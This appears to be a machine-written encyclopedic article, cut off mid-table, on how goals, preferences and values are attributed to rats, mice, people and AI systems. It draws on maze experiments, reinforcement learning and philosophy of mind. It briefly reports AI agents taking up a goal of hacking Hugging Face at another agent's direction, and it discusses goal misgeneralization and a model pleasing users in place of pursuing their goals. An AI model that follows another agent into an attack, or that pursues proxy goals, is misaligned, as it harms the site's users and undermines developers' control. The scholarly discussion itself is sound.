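# How goals, preferences and values are identified in people, animals and AI systems

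## Goals, preferences, values and the evidence for them

Attributing a goal to a person, an animal or a machine means saying what it is trying to bring about. When a mouse in a maze turns left at a fork, towards the cheese, anyone watching will say that it wants the cheese. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all asked what could justify that claim and what would make it true. They have asked the same about the claims that the mouse prefers cheese to water and that it values food. All three claims sound similar but need different evidence.

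We can conclude very little from one left turn, because three different explanations predict it. The mouse may have a habit of turning left. It may be heading for a particular place, such as the corner under the window, because it has eaten there before. Or it may be after cheese, and would go wherever the cheese was.

In the 1940s, psychologists began testing whether animals, mostly rats, find food by repeating a learned turn or by going to a learned place. Goodman (2021) reviews their findings in *Place vs. Response Learning*. The usual test uses a plus-shaped maze. During training, the rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the west arm, so it has to turn left. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. A rat that has learned to turn left now ends up in the east arm, while a rat that has learned where the food is turns right and ends up in the west arm. *Apparatus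 design and behavioural testing protocol* describes the same test for mice, in which the experimenter turns a T-shaped maze through 180 degrees, leaves the landmarks in the room where they were, and cleans the arms with ethanol so that the mice can't find the food by following a scent trail.

The result depends on how long the animal has been trained. Most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot, though this order sometimes reverses in water mazes. Rats are also more likely to repeat the turn in bare rooms or under stress. Frank Restle reviewed the early experiments and concluded that rats are not by nature one kind of learner or the other. So the same explanation of the same turn can be right early in a rat's training and wrong later.

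The test also doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the place where it sits. Finding out requires moving the cheese, but a mouse that then runs to the old corner may want cheese as much as ever and be mistaken about where it is. An animal's actions depend on both what it wants and what it believes. An observer therefore needs some assumption about how wants produce actions, a *behavioural model*, before counting any turn as evidence of a want.

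### The terms

A *system* here is whatever has the goal, such as a person, an animal, a simple device or a program. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system acts to bring about or maintain. If the attribution is right, the mouse's goal is to have the cheese. A *final goal* is one that the system pursues for its own sake, and a *sub-goal* is one that it pursues because reaching it helps with a further goal. Eating may be a final goal for the mouse, while getting into the left arm is a sub-goal. The same goal can be both final and a sub-goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

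A *desire* is the state of wanting something, whether or not any action follows. On the most common theory, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A mouse shut in its cage can desire cheese in this sense without pursuing any. The definition includes belief because otherwise any tendency to produce a result would count as a desire for it. A woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left would desire left turns.

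An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action. Someone may desire both a late film and an early night, but once she intends the early night, she has settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and the further aim with which one does it. The last of these, such as the aim of getting cheese when opening the fridge, is the closest to a goal. A mouse may have an aim of this kind, but it is much more doubtful that it has intentions for next week.

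A system has a *preference* when it ranks one option above another. "The mouse wants cheese" evaluates one thing, whereas "the mouse prefers cheese to water" compares two, and the mouse may well want both. The turn in the maze does not show whether the mouse prefers cheese to water, because no water was on offer.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. If the mouse prefers cheese to water, we can assign 2 to cheese and 1 to water, or 200 and 1. The numbers represent only a ranking, not amounts of pleasure. Economists once treated them as amounts of pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that no one had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should use only the ranking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006).

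A *value* is a standard by which a system judges options and also its own preferences. A smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, and thinks worse of herself for it, is applying a value. By this definition, "the mouse values food" is a much stronger claim than "the mouse wants cheese", because it implies that the mouse can assess its own liking for cheese. Behavior in a maze is not evidence of that ability. People also use "the mouse values food" loosely, to mean only that food ranks high for the mouse. In formulas, "value" means a number for how good an option is to the chooser.

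### States, actions, policy and reward

AI researchers mostly describe goals using terms from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the main terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a mouse in a maze, it includes the positions of the mouse, the walls and the cheese, and how hungry the mouse is. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every state. For example, "at this fork, go left" could be part of the mouse's policy.

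After each action the learner receives a single number, the *reward*. A *reward function* assigns these numbers to states or actions, and the learner's task is to maximize their total over time, which can mean accepting less now for more later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the reward in the cheese maze, an environment AI researchers use, as +1 for collecting the cheese. A robot escaping a maze often gets −1 for every step, which makes the shortest way out the best one.

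The chapter treats anything a system cannot change at will as part of its environment, including an animal's muscles and the process inside its body that computes reward. For example, the mouse can choose to leave the cheese alone but cannot simply decide that cheese will be unrewarding.

The reward hypothesis, as the textbook calls it, holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Trainers who use this idea to set a task should reward only the goal itself. A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning. If its trainers also reward capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, because captures then earn reward whether or not they help it win.

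Even with the right reward function, a trained system may not pursue what the reward was for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a neural network to solve mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. As with the mouse, a mistaken belief about where the cheese is could explain this, but it is a weaker explanation here because the cheese is visible in the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that a network with the same failing went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, which the study describes as pursuing more than one goal. It is therefore too simple to say that such a network wants the cheese or that it wants the corner. We also need separate names for the reward function, which records what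 the trainers scored, and the goal, which is what the trained system pursues.

### Noisily rational choice

Nobody chooses perfectly consistently. A mouse that likes cheese better than water will sometimes go to the water, and an observer who took every choice at face value would have to say that its preference had flipped. The usual remedy is to assume *noisily rational choice*: the system chooses better options more often, without always choosing the best. The rule is

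$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \, V(a)),$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$, $V(a)$ is the value of that option to the chooser, and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. To get actual probabilities, one computes the exponential for every option and divides each by the sum.

If cheese is worth 1 more than water to the mouse and $\beta$ is 1.39, the odds that it chooses cheese over water are $\exp(1.39 \times 1)$, or about 4 to 1, so it chooses cheese about 80 per cent of the time. When $\beta$ is 0, it chooses each half the time, whatever their values. When $\beta$ is 3, it chooses cheese about 95 per cent of the time, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to choosing cheese every time.

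Adding 10 to both values changes nothing, because the rule uses only the gap between them. The size of that gap matters, so the values carry more information than a ranking, and 2 and 1 predict different behaviour from 200 and 1. But the 80/20 split alone doesn't reveal the size of the gap, because a gap of 2 with $\beta$ at 0.695 gives the same split. A mouse that cares a lot and chooses carelessly behaves exactly like one that cares half as much and chooses with twice the precision, and more trials of the same choice will not tell them apart.

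### Four sources of evidence

Observers have four things to go on: a system's actions, its choices between offers, its internal states, and its reports about itself.

Actions are the easiest evidence to collect, since the observer only has to watch. The plus-maze shows that the same action can fit rival attributions, and that researchers can test between them by changing the situation so that they predict different behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning automates the inference by computing a reward function from observed behaviour.

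A choice between offers is an action too, but one for which the observer knows the alternatives, because somebody has put them there. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, ran close to the ideal version with hungry and thirsty mice. They held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one giving water and the other salted liquid food. A smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which one it got. Over 22 sessions with 15 mice, the thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. (The experimenters measured each need by how much the mouse went on to drink or eat before it stopped, so the measure of need itself came from behaviour.)

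However, each mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and when the two needs were about equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The noisily rational rule assumes that each choice is independent of the last, so someone who applied it to a run of ten drinks would infer a strong preference for water in an animal that was just as hungry as it was thirsty.

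Richman and colleagues also recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once. In the second before the smell arrived, about a fifth of them carried information about which spout the mouse would choose. When the experimenters used light to switch on neurons that normally respond to thirst, mice that were hungry but not thirsty tended to switch to water, and they kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the light went off. The stimulation is stronger evidence than the recordings, because activity that predicts a choice may not cause it. Researchers can read and alter an artificial neural network's internal activity far more completely than a mouse's, but they still have to work out what that activity represents.

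Self-reports are quick and can be very specific. A person can say that she wants the cheese for tomorrow's guests, which watching her at the fridge would not reveal, but she can also be wrong or lying. The mouse cannot give self-reports. Language models give them readily, but researchers have to find out whether the reports are connected to what drives the model's behaviour, as with the lick and the left turn.

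Usually one system identifies another's goals, but people also have to work out their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists introspection, observation and logical inference as ways someone with no clear preference ranking in mind may discover one. A person who cannot say whether she prefers the city or the coast may learn something by noticing where she keeps looking at flats. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a desire for a new inkstand makes someone move clumsily and break the old one, though the desire never appears in that person's thoughts or feelings. A bystander could be better placed to notice such a desire than the person who has it. A system identifying its own goal has evidence that outsiders lack, but it still has to interpret that evidence and can reach the wrong answer.

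### Language models and agents

A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and running it repeatedly produces more text. Developers make chat assistants by training such a model further to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences. A *language-model agent* is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model's output can open a web page or run a program, and the result becomes further input. An agent can run for hours without a person approving each step.

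Some people object that software has no goals of its own, only those of its users. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts this for calculators but thinks that for agents it is increasingly useful to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. An agent's goals and beliefs both affect whether it does harm. In Levine's example, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal but a bad map can still set the pizza down in traffic.

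People who build agents therefore need to know what their agents pursue, and the network in the cheese maze shows that they cannot find out by looking up what they rewarded. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by ASIS International, calls systems "misaligned" when their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend, and links such conflicts to a higher risk of losing control of the systems. An agent's goal can also come from a source other than its training or its operator. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal.

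## What makes it true that a system has a goal

Two people could agree on every command that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran and still disagree about whether the agents had the goal of hacking Hugging Face. One of them might think the agents were only producing text that happened to run as code. Their disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, and philosophers have three main answers. Interpretationists say that whether a system has a goal depends on the best explanation of its behaviour. Representationalists say it depends on the states inside the system, and defenders of the selected-function account say it depends on the history that shaped the system.

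### Three accounts

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett compares two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, it is like having a virus, in that there is a fact inside the person about which observers make better or worse guesses. On the second, it is like having style or talent. A pianist is talented if her playing fits that description, so nobody needs to look for the talent in her brain. *Interpretationism* takes the second view of both beliefs and desires, and holds that a system has the ones that best explain its behaviour. Dennett thought that the facts were still objective, but that only someone using a certain method of prediction could see them.

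DeVita quotes Dennett's method in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026). The observer assumes the system is rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis reached similar views by asking how anyone could interpret a complete stranger. Davidson argued that the interpreter has to assume the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, since otherwise any utterance could mean anything. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. He answered that Karl has the beliefs and desires that make the best overall sense of him as a rational person with his particular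 history.

*Representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, is closer to the virus view. It holds that a goal is an internal state that represents some state of affairs and has the right causal role. David Chalmers, whom DeVita also quotes, points out that finding a representation of some proposition inside an AI system would not show whether the system wants it to be true, believes it or is supposing it. On the representationalist view, the difference lies in the state's causal role. In a mouse, a state that represents cheese in the left arm of a maze is a belief if it disappears when the mouse sees that the arm is empty, and a desire if it keeps the mouse working to get cheese into the arm.

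*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions that theories have converged on for an internal state to represent something, such as cheese. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. But these conditions don't allow for error. If flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, the state carries information about flies-or-bees, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

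The usual fix is the selected-function account, which appeals to what the state is *for*. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan built a theory of mind on a related idea. On her account, the frog's state is about flies because catching flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, and a desire has the function of helping to bring about the thing desired. Learning can play the same role as evolution, so a trained network can have functions too.

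The selected-function account explains mistakes well, but it has trouble distinguishing between outcomes that always occurred together during selection. When the maze-solving network was trained, the changes that led it to the cheese also led it to the corner. If its function is to reach cheese, because the trainers rewarded cheese, then it malfunctions when it runs past the cheese to an empty corner. That describes how it fell short of what the trainers wanted, but its next move is easier to predict if we say its goal is the corner. The account seems to identify what a system is supposed to pursue, which may differ from its actual goal.

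### The interpretationist argument

Interpretationism asks for the least: no particular wiring and no particular past. The argument for it has three premises.

1. Treating some systems as having goals and beliefs predicts their behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances.
2. No other description that an observer could actually use predicts it as well.
3. When both of these hold, nothing more is needed for the system to have those goals and beliefs.

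One worry about premise 1 is that attributing desires predicts nothing, because an observer can fit any desire to any action by adding a mistaken belief, as with the mouse that runs to the cheese's old corner. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reply that a good explanation must be *accurate*, have *power* (it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and be *tractable* (the predictions are easy to derive). "She wants coffee" meets these conditions, because it implies that she will not want more after several cups and may well want some tomorrow. Desires do not explain why people shiver or misspeak, but the attribution only has to explain enough of what they do.

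Premise 2 answers the objection that interpretationism makes goals too easy to have. We could explain an apple's fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. That explanation is tractable, but it has no power, because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall. Gravity explains the fall much better. Comparing explanations in this way also means that interpretationists don't have to attribute goals to every system that fools somebody. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could convince a person that it had intentions. According to Lederman and Mahowald, that person would be wrong, because a description of ELIZA as a lookup table also predicts its blunders.

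However, the premise seems to make goals depend on who is observing. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and asks whether people would have no wants because the Martians don't need to talk about them. He thinks the Martians would be missing something. Suppose an Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. The Earthling can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian would have to track an enormous number of particles to make the same prediction, and would find the Earthling's success miraculous. The husband's behaviour follows a pattern that survives changes of route, traffic and weather, and the Martian doesn't see this pattern by tracking particles.

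DeVita objects that although we can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to find dust, that explanation does not track reality, and the same goes for language models. An interpretationist will ask what reality it fails to track if it predicts well and no rival predicts better. DeVita answers that words like "want" bring in the psychology of living things. So he is objecting to premise 3, since he assumes that having a goal takes more than a pattern in behaviour.

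The other serious objection to premise 3 is that several attributions may fit a system's behaviour equally well. If fitting the behaviour is enough to make an attribution true, they would all be true, even when they conflict. An interpretationist can reply that a true attribution must fit everything the system would do in any situation, not just what it has done so far. The rival explanations of the mouse's left turn are equally good only for its behaviour so far, and on this view the true one is whichever would fit the results of every further test, whether or not anyone runs it.

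Ties that no test could break are harder, and formal results show that they exist when observers may choose both the goal and how it produces action. Davidson thought the remaining differences were harmless, like the difference between giving a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. That comparison fits some ties, such as doubling all the numbers in a utility function that only ranks options, but not a tie between "she wants this and is competent" and "she wants the opposite and always blunders", because we would help those two people in different ways. Lewis went further and held that two perfect but different solutions would prove that we had not yet found all the principles for interpreting people. This is a statement of faith, and anyone who accepts it has to say what the missing principles are. If they concern the system's internal workings, interpretationists have accepted part of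 the rival view.

### Four test cases

Dennett writes in Philosophy Now that one can treat a thermostat as an agent that "wants" a certain temperature and updates its "belief" about the current one. A thermostat also has a goal by the definition used here, since it acts to maintain a state of affairs. But the rule "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts its behavior just as well. *True Believers* adds that nothing about the simple device makes its goal one about warmth, because the same switch, attached to a float, could keep a water tank full. If an engineer gives it more ways to sense and produce heat, fewer interpretations fit, and it starts to be useful to talk about what the device wants. Dennett sees no sharp line between this device and a person.

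His example is a lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would always be right to predict from this that the lectern will stay put, but we could predict that without attributing beliefs or desires to it. The example also shows that having a function is not enough for having a goal. Carpenters make lecterns to hold notes, but a lectern does nothing to stop the notes from sliding off.

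*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because of how they process information. Block's best-known example is a **lookup-table machine**. Programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The example also works for goals. Suppose the machine keeps returning to its request for a loan, however the other person changes the subject. Assuming that it wants a loan predicts this behavior well, and nobody could predict it from the table itself, which would have more entries than the universe has particles. Yet it is hard to believe that a machine that only finds and prints lines wants anything.

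An interpretationist can reply that the machine and a person differ in behaviour. After an hour the table runs out, and anyone who attributed the goal to the machine will wrongly expect another request. But Block can always make the table longer. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, makes it unintelligent. Others say that a machine nobody could build is no guide to what goals are. Interpretationism would then give the right answer for systems of feasible size, because such systems can behave so flexibly only if they compress a great deal of information. This is plausible, though anyone who accepts it concedes that something about a system's inner workings matters.

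In Davidson's **Swampman** thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which has his internal structure but no history, walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. By Dennett's method, we would attribute to it a desire to go home. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts at first, because it had never encountered the things its words seem to be about. Representationalists also disagree about whether its internal states have content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that Fodor grounds content in lawful causal connections, which Swampman has, while Dretske grounds it in a period of learning, which Swampman lacks. On Millikan's account, Swampman has no goals until it acquires a history, however well it finds its way around.

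| | Interpretationism | Representationalism | Selected function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees | Barely, since a simpler description does as well | Usually no: it registers the temperature but has little that could count as a desire | Yes, in a sense that depends on its makers |
| Lectern stays put | No | No | No, its function is to hold notes |
| Lookup-table machine asks for a loan | Yes, if only behaviour counts | No | No, its function is to give sensible replies |
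| Swampman heads home | Yes for Dennett, no for Davidson | Depends on the theory of content | No |

No account gives an answer that everyone accepts in all four cases. Interpretationism is weakest on the lookup table, and the selected-function account is weakest on Swampman. Representationalism agrees best with common judgement here, but only if someone can say which internal states count, and that is easier for imaginary machines than for real ones.

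### Do language models have desires?

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but Millière and Buckner note that they also produce text that is not in it and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A model is therefore not a lookup table. Sceptics have a better comparison in a library, which passes on what people have written without wanting anything. Lederman and Mahowald examine this view and find it stronger than it looks. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old ones. If a program swaps the names in a biography and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false, but its meaning comes from the original.

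Names that a model invents are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked a model for a story that gave a historical figure an invented name, and it called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody in the training data used that name for him, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it, which a librarian can have but a library cannot. If readers could supply the meaning instead, a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day would be speaking English.

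In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the same link between meaning and intention, but argue that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. Whether the new names are evidence of intentions therefore depends on whether it seems more certain that the story refers to Robespierre or that the model intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the example should raise our confidence somewhat.

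A more common argument is that a model "just" predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. An account of how neurons sense warmth and an account of what the sensing is for can both be true. In the same way, a system that does arithmetic on matrices can also have beliefs and desires. The paper also distinguishes *deep* mental concepts, which require a particular mechanism, from *shallow* ones, which do not. Nausea is deep, but desire is plausibly shallow, so a system could want something without being able to feel sick or be in pain.

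Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. One part is whether models represent the world. They argue that models do, because models have internal states that carry information, affect output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and arise from a process of selection. Their leading example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

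They think the evidence leaves open whether models have stable dispositions to act, which desires also require. As evidence for such dispositions, they cite coding agents that break a task into sub-goals, write and test the code, and try again when a plan fails. As evidence against, they note that the user sets the agent's objective, that many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and that the behaviour may come from a patchwork of training, system instructions and prompts with no clear order among them. The first objection seems the weakest, since people who adopt goals from their employers still have those goals. The third is more serious because a patchwork could make the agent's behaviour hard to predict.

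Models often behave very differently when a user rephrases a request, which is a reason to doubt that they have stable goals. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, so the agent in a chess session may want to win and have no interest in poetry. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. These replies attribute different goals to the same chess session. If the user hates losing, an agent that wants to win will still try to win, while an agent that wants to please may let the user win.

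A system that fails some versions of a task may still have the capacity being tested. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to models by default and stop doing so if we find a better explanation. They advise much more caution about attributing consciousness.

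Other philosophers want to predict a system's behavior by attributing mental states to it, without claiming that it really has them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk of a chatbot's mind as make-believe. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that we can predict a character in a play because a writer or actor with a real mind has worked out what the character would do. If nothing in the chatbot has a mind, something else must explain why the make-believe predicts its behavior. The human writing in the training data might explain it, but the paper finds this less convincing for assistants that keep a steady personality and use tools.

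In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-desire if it behaves as if it had the desire, whether or not it really does. DeVita finds explanations that appeal to quasi-desires hollow, but they are still enough for predicting what an agent will do next. On a strict interpretationist view, behaving this way is all there is to having a desire, so quasi-desires are real desires.

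All of this assumes that the attributions predict well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers have had no systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do in new circumstances. Without such a test, the interpretationist case rests on everyday success with chatbots and on agents finishing their tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representationalists may be in a better position in the long run, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model but not of a person.

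The selected-function account has the same problem with language models as it had with the cheese and the corner. Pretraining selects for predicting text. Later training selects for answers that people rate highly, and Millière and Buckner report an argument that this can give internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. But helpful answers are usually also the ones raters like, so the history of selection may not settle whether the function of the model's states is to help people or to please raters.

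### What would have the goal

Someone who says that "the AI" wants something could mean the trained network, the character it presents or the agent a company has deployed with particular instructions. These can have different goals. A single network may be playing chess with one user and writing a villain's speech for another at the same time.

This makes the network itself a poor candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of desires describes it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in several states and each server may handle many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin favour the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation,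 wherever the computing happens, together with two rival candidates based on the character.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no lasting character exists in conversations with AI, only an illusion that users create from a series of separate computations joined by a transcript. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) disagree, but they begin with a case that seems to support him. Two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Each can predict the queen's next move from the queen's wishes, but what her player wants and knows about the role predicts it equally well, and also explains what happens when someone steps out of character. The players' two minds explain everything that adding minds for the two characters would, so the queen has no mind of her own.

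Keeling and Street argue that a language model has no player behind the character, because the network has no coherent psychology of its own. The character's wants are therefore the best basis for predicting what the model will do. The character also isn't merely imagined by the user, the way the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines a personality for his volleyball, Wilson. People who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can ask it and find out, whereas people who tried to predict Wilson separately would have no reason to agree. The argument depends on there being no player, but there would be one if the network had a stable wish to please the user, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest.

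Beckmann and Butlin have some evidence that a character depends on more than the text of a conversation. They took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a conscious being, and altered the stored internal activity from its earlier replies while leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unaltered model answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the altered one answered "language model" all ten times. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it suggests that the character persists partly through internal states, the kind of connection Birch said was absent.

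The character can also change during a conversation, and the new one may have different aims. On the virtual-instance view, one mind has then changed its goals, while on what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, a second mind has replaced the first. The choice between these views affects who could be harmed or held responsible, but an observer can use either to predict the next reply.

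A description of a deployed agent's goals should also take its instructions into account. Beckmann and Butlin cite a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that an assistant desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals its prompt specifies. On this view, a coding agent gets its goal of making the tests pass from its prompt, and its reluctance to delete the user's files from its training. If an operator replaces the prompt, the agent loses the goal of making the tests pass but should still be reluctant to delete files. Researchers who examine only the network will therefore miss the goal that comes from the prompt, and they cannot tell from a single deployment which goals will persist in the next.

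## Goal-directed behaviour and how it is measured

Behaviour is *goal-directed* to the extent that the pursuit of a goal explains it. Success alone isn't enough to establish this, since a mouse that always turns left gets the cheese every time if the cheese is always on the left. Similarly, a coding agent that makes the tests pass may have been pursuing that result, or it may have run a routine that happened to produce it. Psychologists and AI researchers have tried several ways to measure how far behaviour is goal-directed.

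Psychologists contrast goal-directed actions with reflexes and habits. A *reflex*, such as blinking at a puff of air, is an automatic response that needs no learning. A *habit* is also automatic, but it is learned by repeating an action in the same situation. In *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, Nelson (2006) gives the example of someone switching on a light. The action is goal-directed if she does it because she wants to read. It is a habit if she does it whenever she enters a dark room, and she may then keep flicking the switch after it has broken. As another example of habit, Nelson quotes a diarist who set out to fetch the car but stopped on the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

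### Making the food unpleasant

The plus-shaped maze can distinguish a learned turn from a learned place, but it can't show whether the rat goes there for the food. To find out, experimenters change how much the animal wants the food and see whether its behaviour changes too. This is called *outcome devaluation*.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. According to Nelson, each rat earned 50 rewards for one press each, then 50 more for an average of nine presses each. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. (The usual method is to let the rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick.) Finally,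 the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so feeling sick can't explain the difference. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately in the same session.

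Withholding food during the test matters because a rat could otherwise press out of habit, taste the food, dislike it and stop. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that seem to have done this. Devaluing the food made no difference to their pressing while the lever produced nothing, but made a clear difference once the food came back. Adams and Dickinson's rats got no food during the test, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant. The test also doesn't depend on the animal's success, since no rat gets anything by pressing and the rats acting for the sake of the food press less.

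In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards, at one press each, with rats that had earned 500. After devaluation, he tested them with a lever that no longer delivered food. The rats with less training pressed less than rats that still liked the food, so their pressing was goal-directed. Devaluation did not reduce pressing in the rats with more training, even though they had also acquired the aversion and pressed less once the lever delivered food again. Pressing had become a habit for them.

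However, repetition only partly explains why rats form habits. Nelson describes a follow-up in which some rats earned food only at the beginning and end of their training and got the rest free. They had far less practice at earning food than the fully trained rats, but they still kept pressing after devaluation. Rats also form habits sooner when rewards depend on the time since the last one than when they depend on the number of presses. Some well-trained rats remain sensitive to devaluation, especially if they learned two actions that earned different foods.

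Having a choice seems to matter in children too. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, had 42 three- and four-year-olds touch pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. The researchers then made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times. Children who had always had a choice of two butterflies now favoured the one that had played the other cartoon. Children who had seen only one butterfly at a time did not, although both groups had watched about the same number of clips.

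A rat or child that keeps responding after devaluation may still be acting for the outcome, if the experimenters did not make it unattractive enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A drop in responding is therefore easier to interpret than no change. Adams guarded against weak devaluation by bringing the food back at the end.

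### Agent or device?

Devaluation works only when the experimenter already suspects a particular goal and can change how much the system wants it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a method for an observer who can only watch. The method compares two ways of predicting the same behaviour. One treats the system as a *device*, which follows rules about its immediate input, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The other treats it as an *agent*, which chooses actions that lead to a goal.

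Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents. Each device picks its move from what is directly in front of it and the move it made last, which allows about 100 trillion different sets of rules. Each agent is heading for one of the four balloons. Both lists allow for mistakes. The observer calculates how probable the triangle's actual path would be for each entry and takes a weighted average over each list. If $M_g$ is the average for agents and $M_d$ the average for devices, and the observer began by thinking the two equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

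$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The results for four of the paths, converted to odds, were:

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
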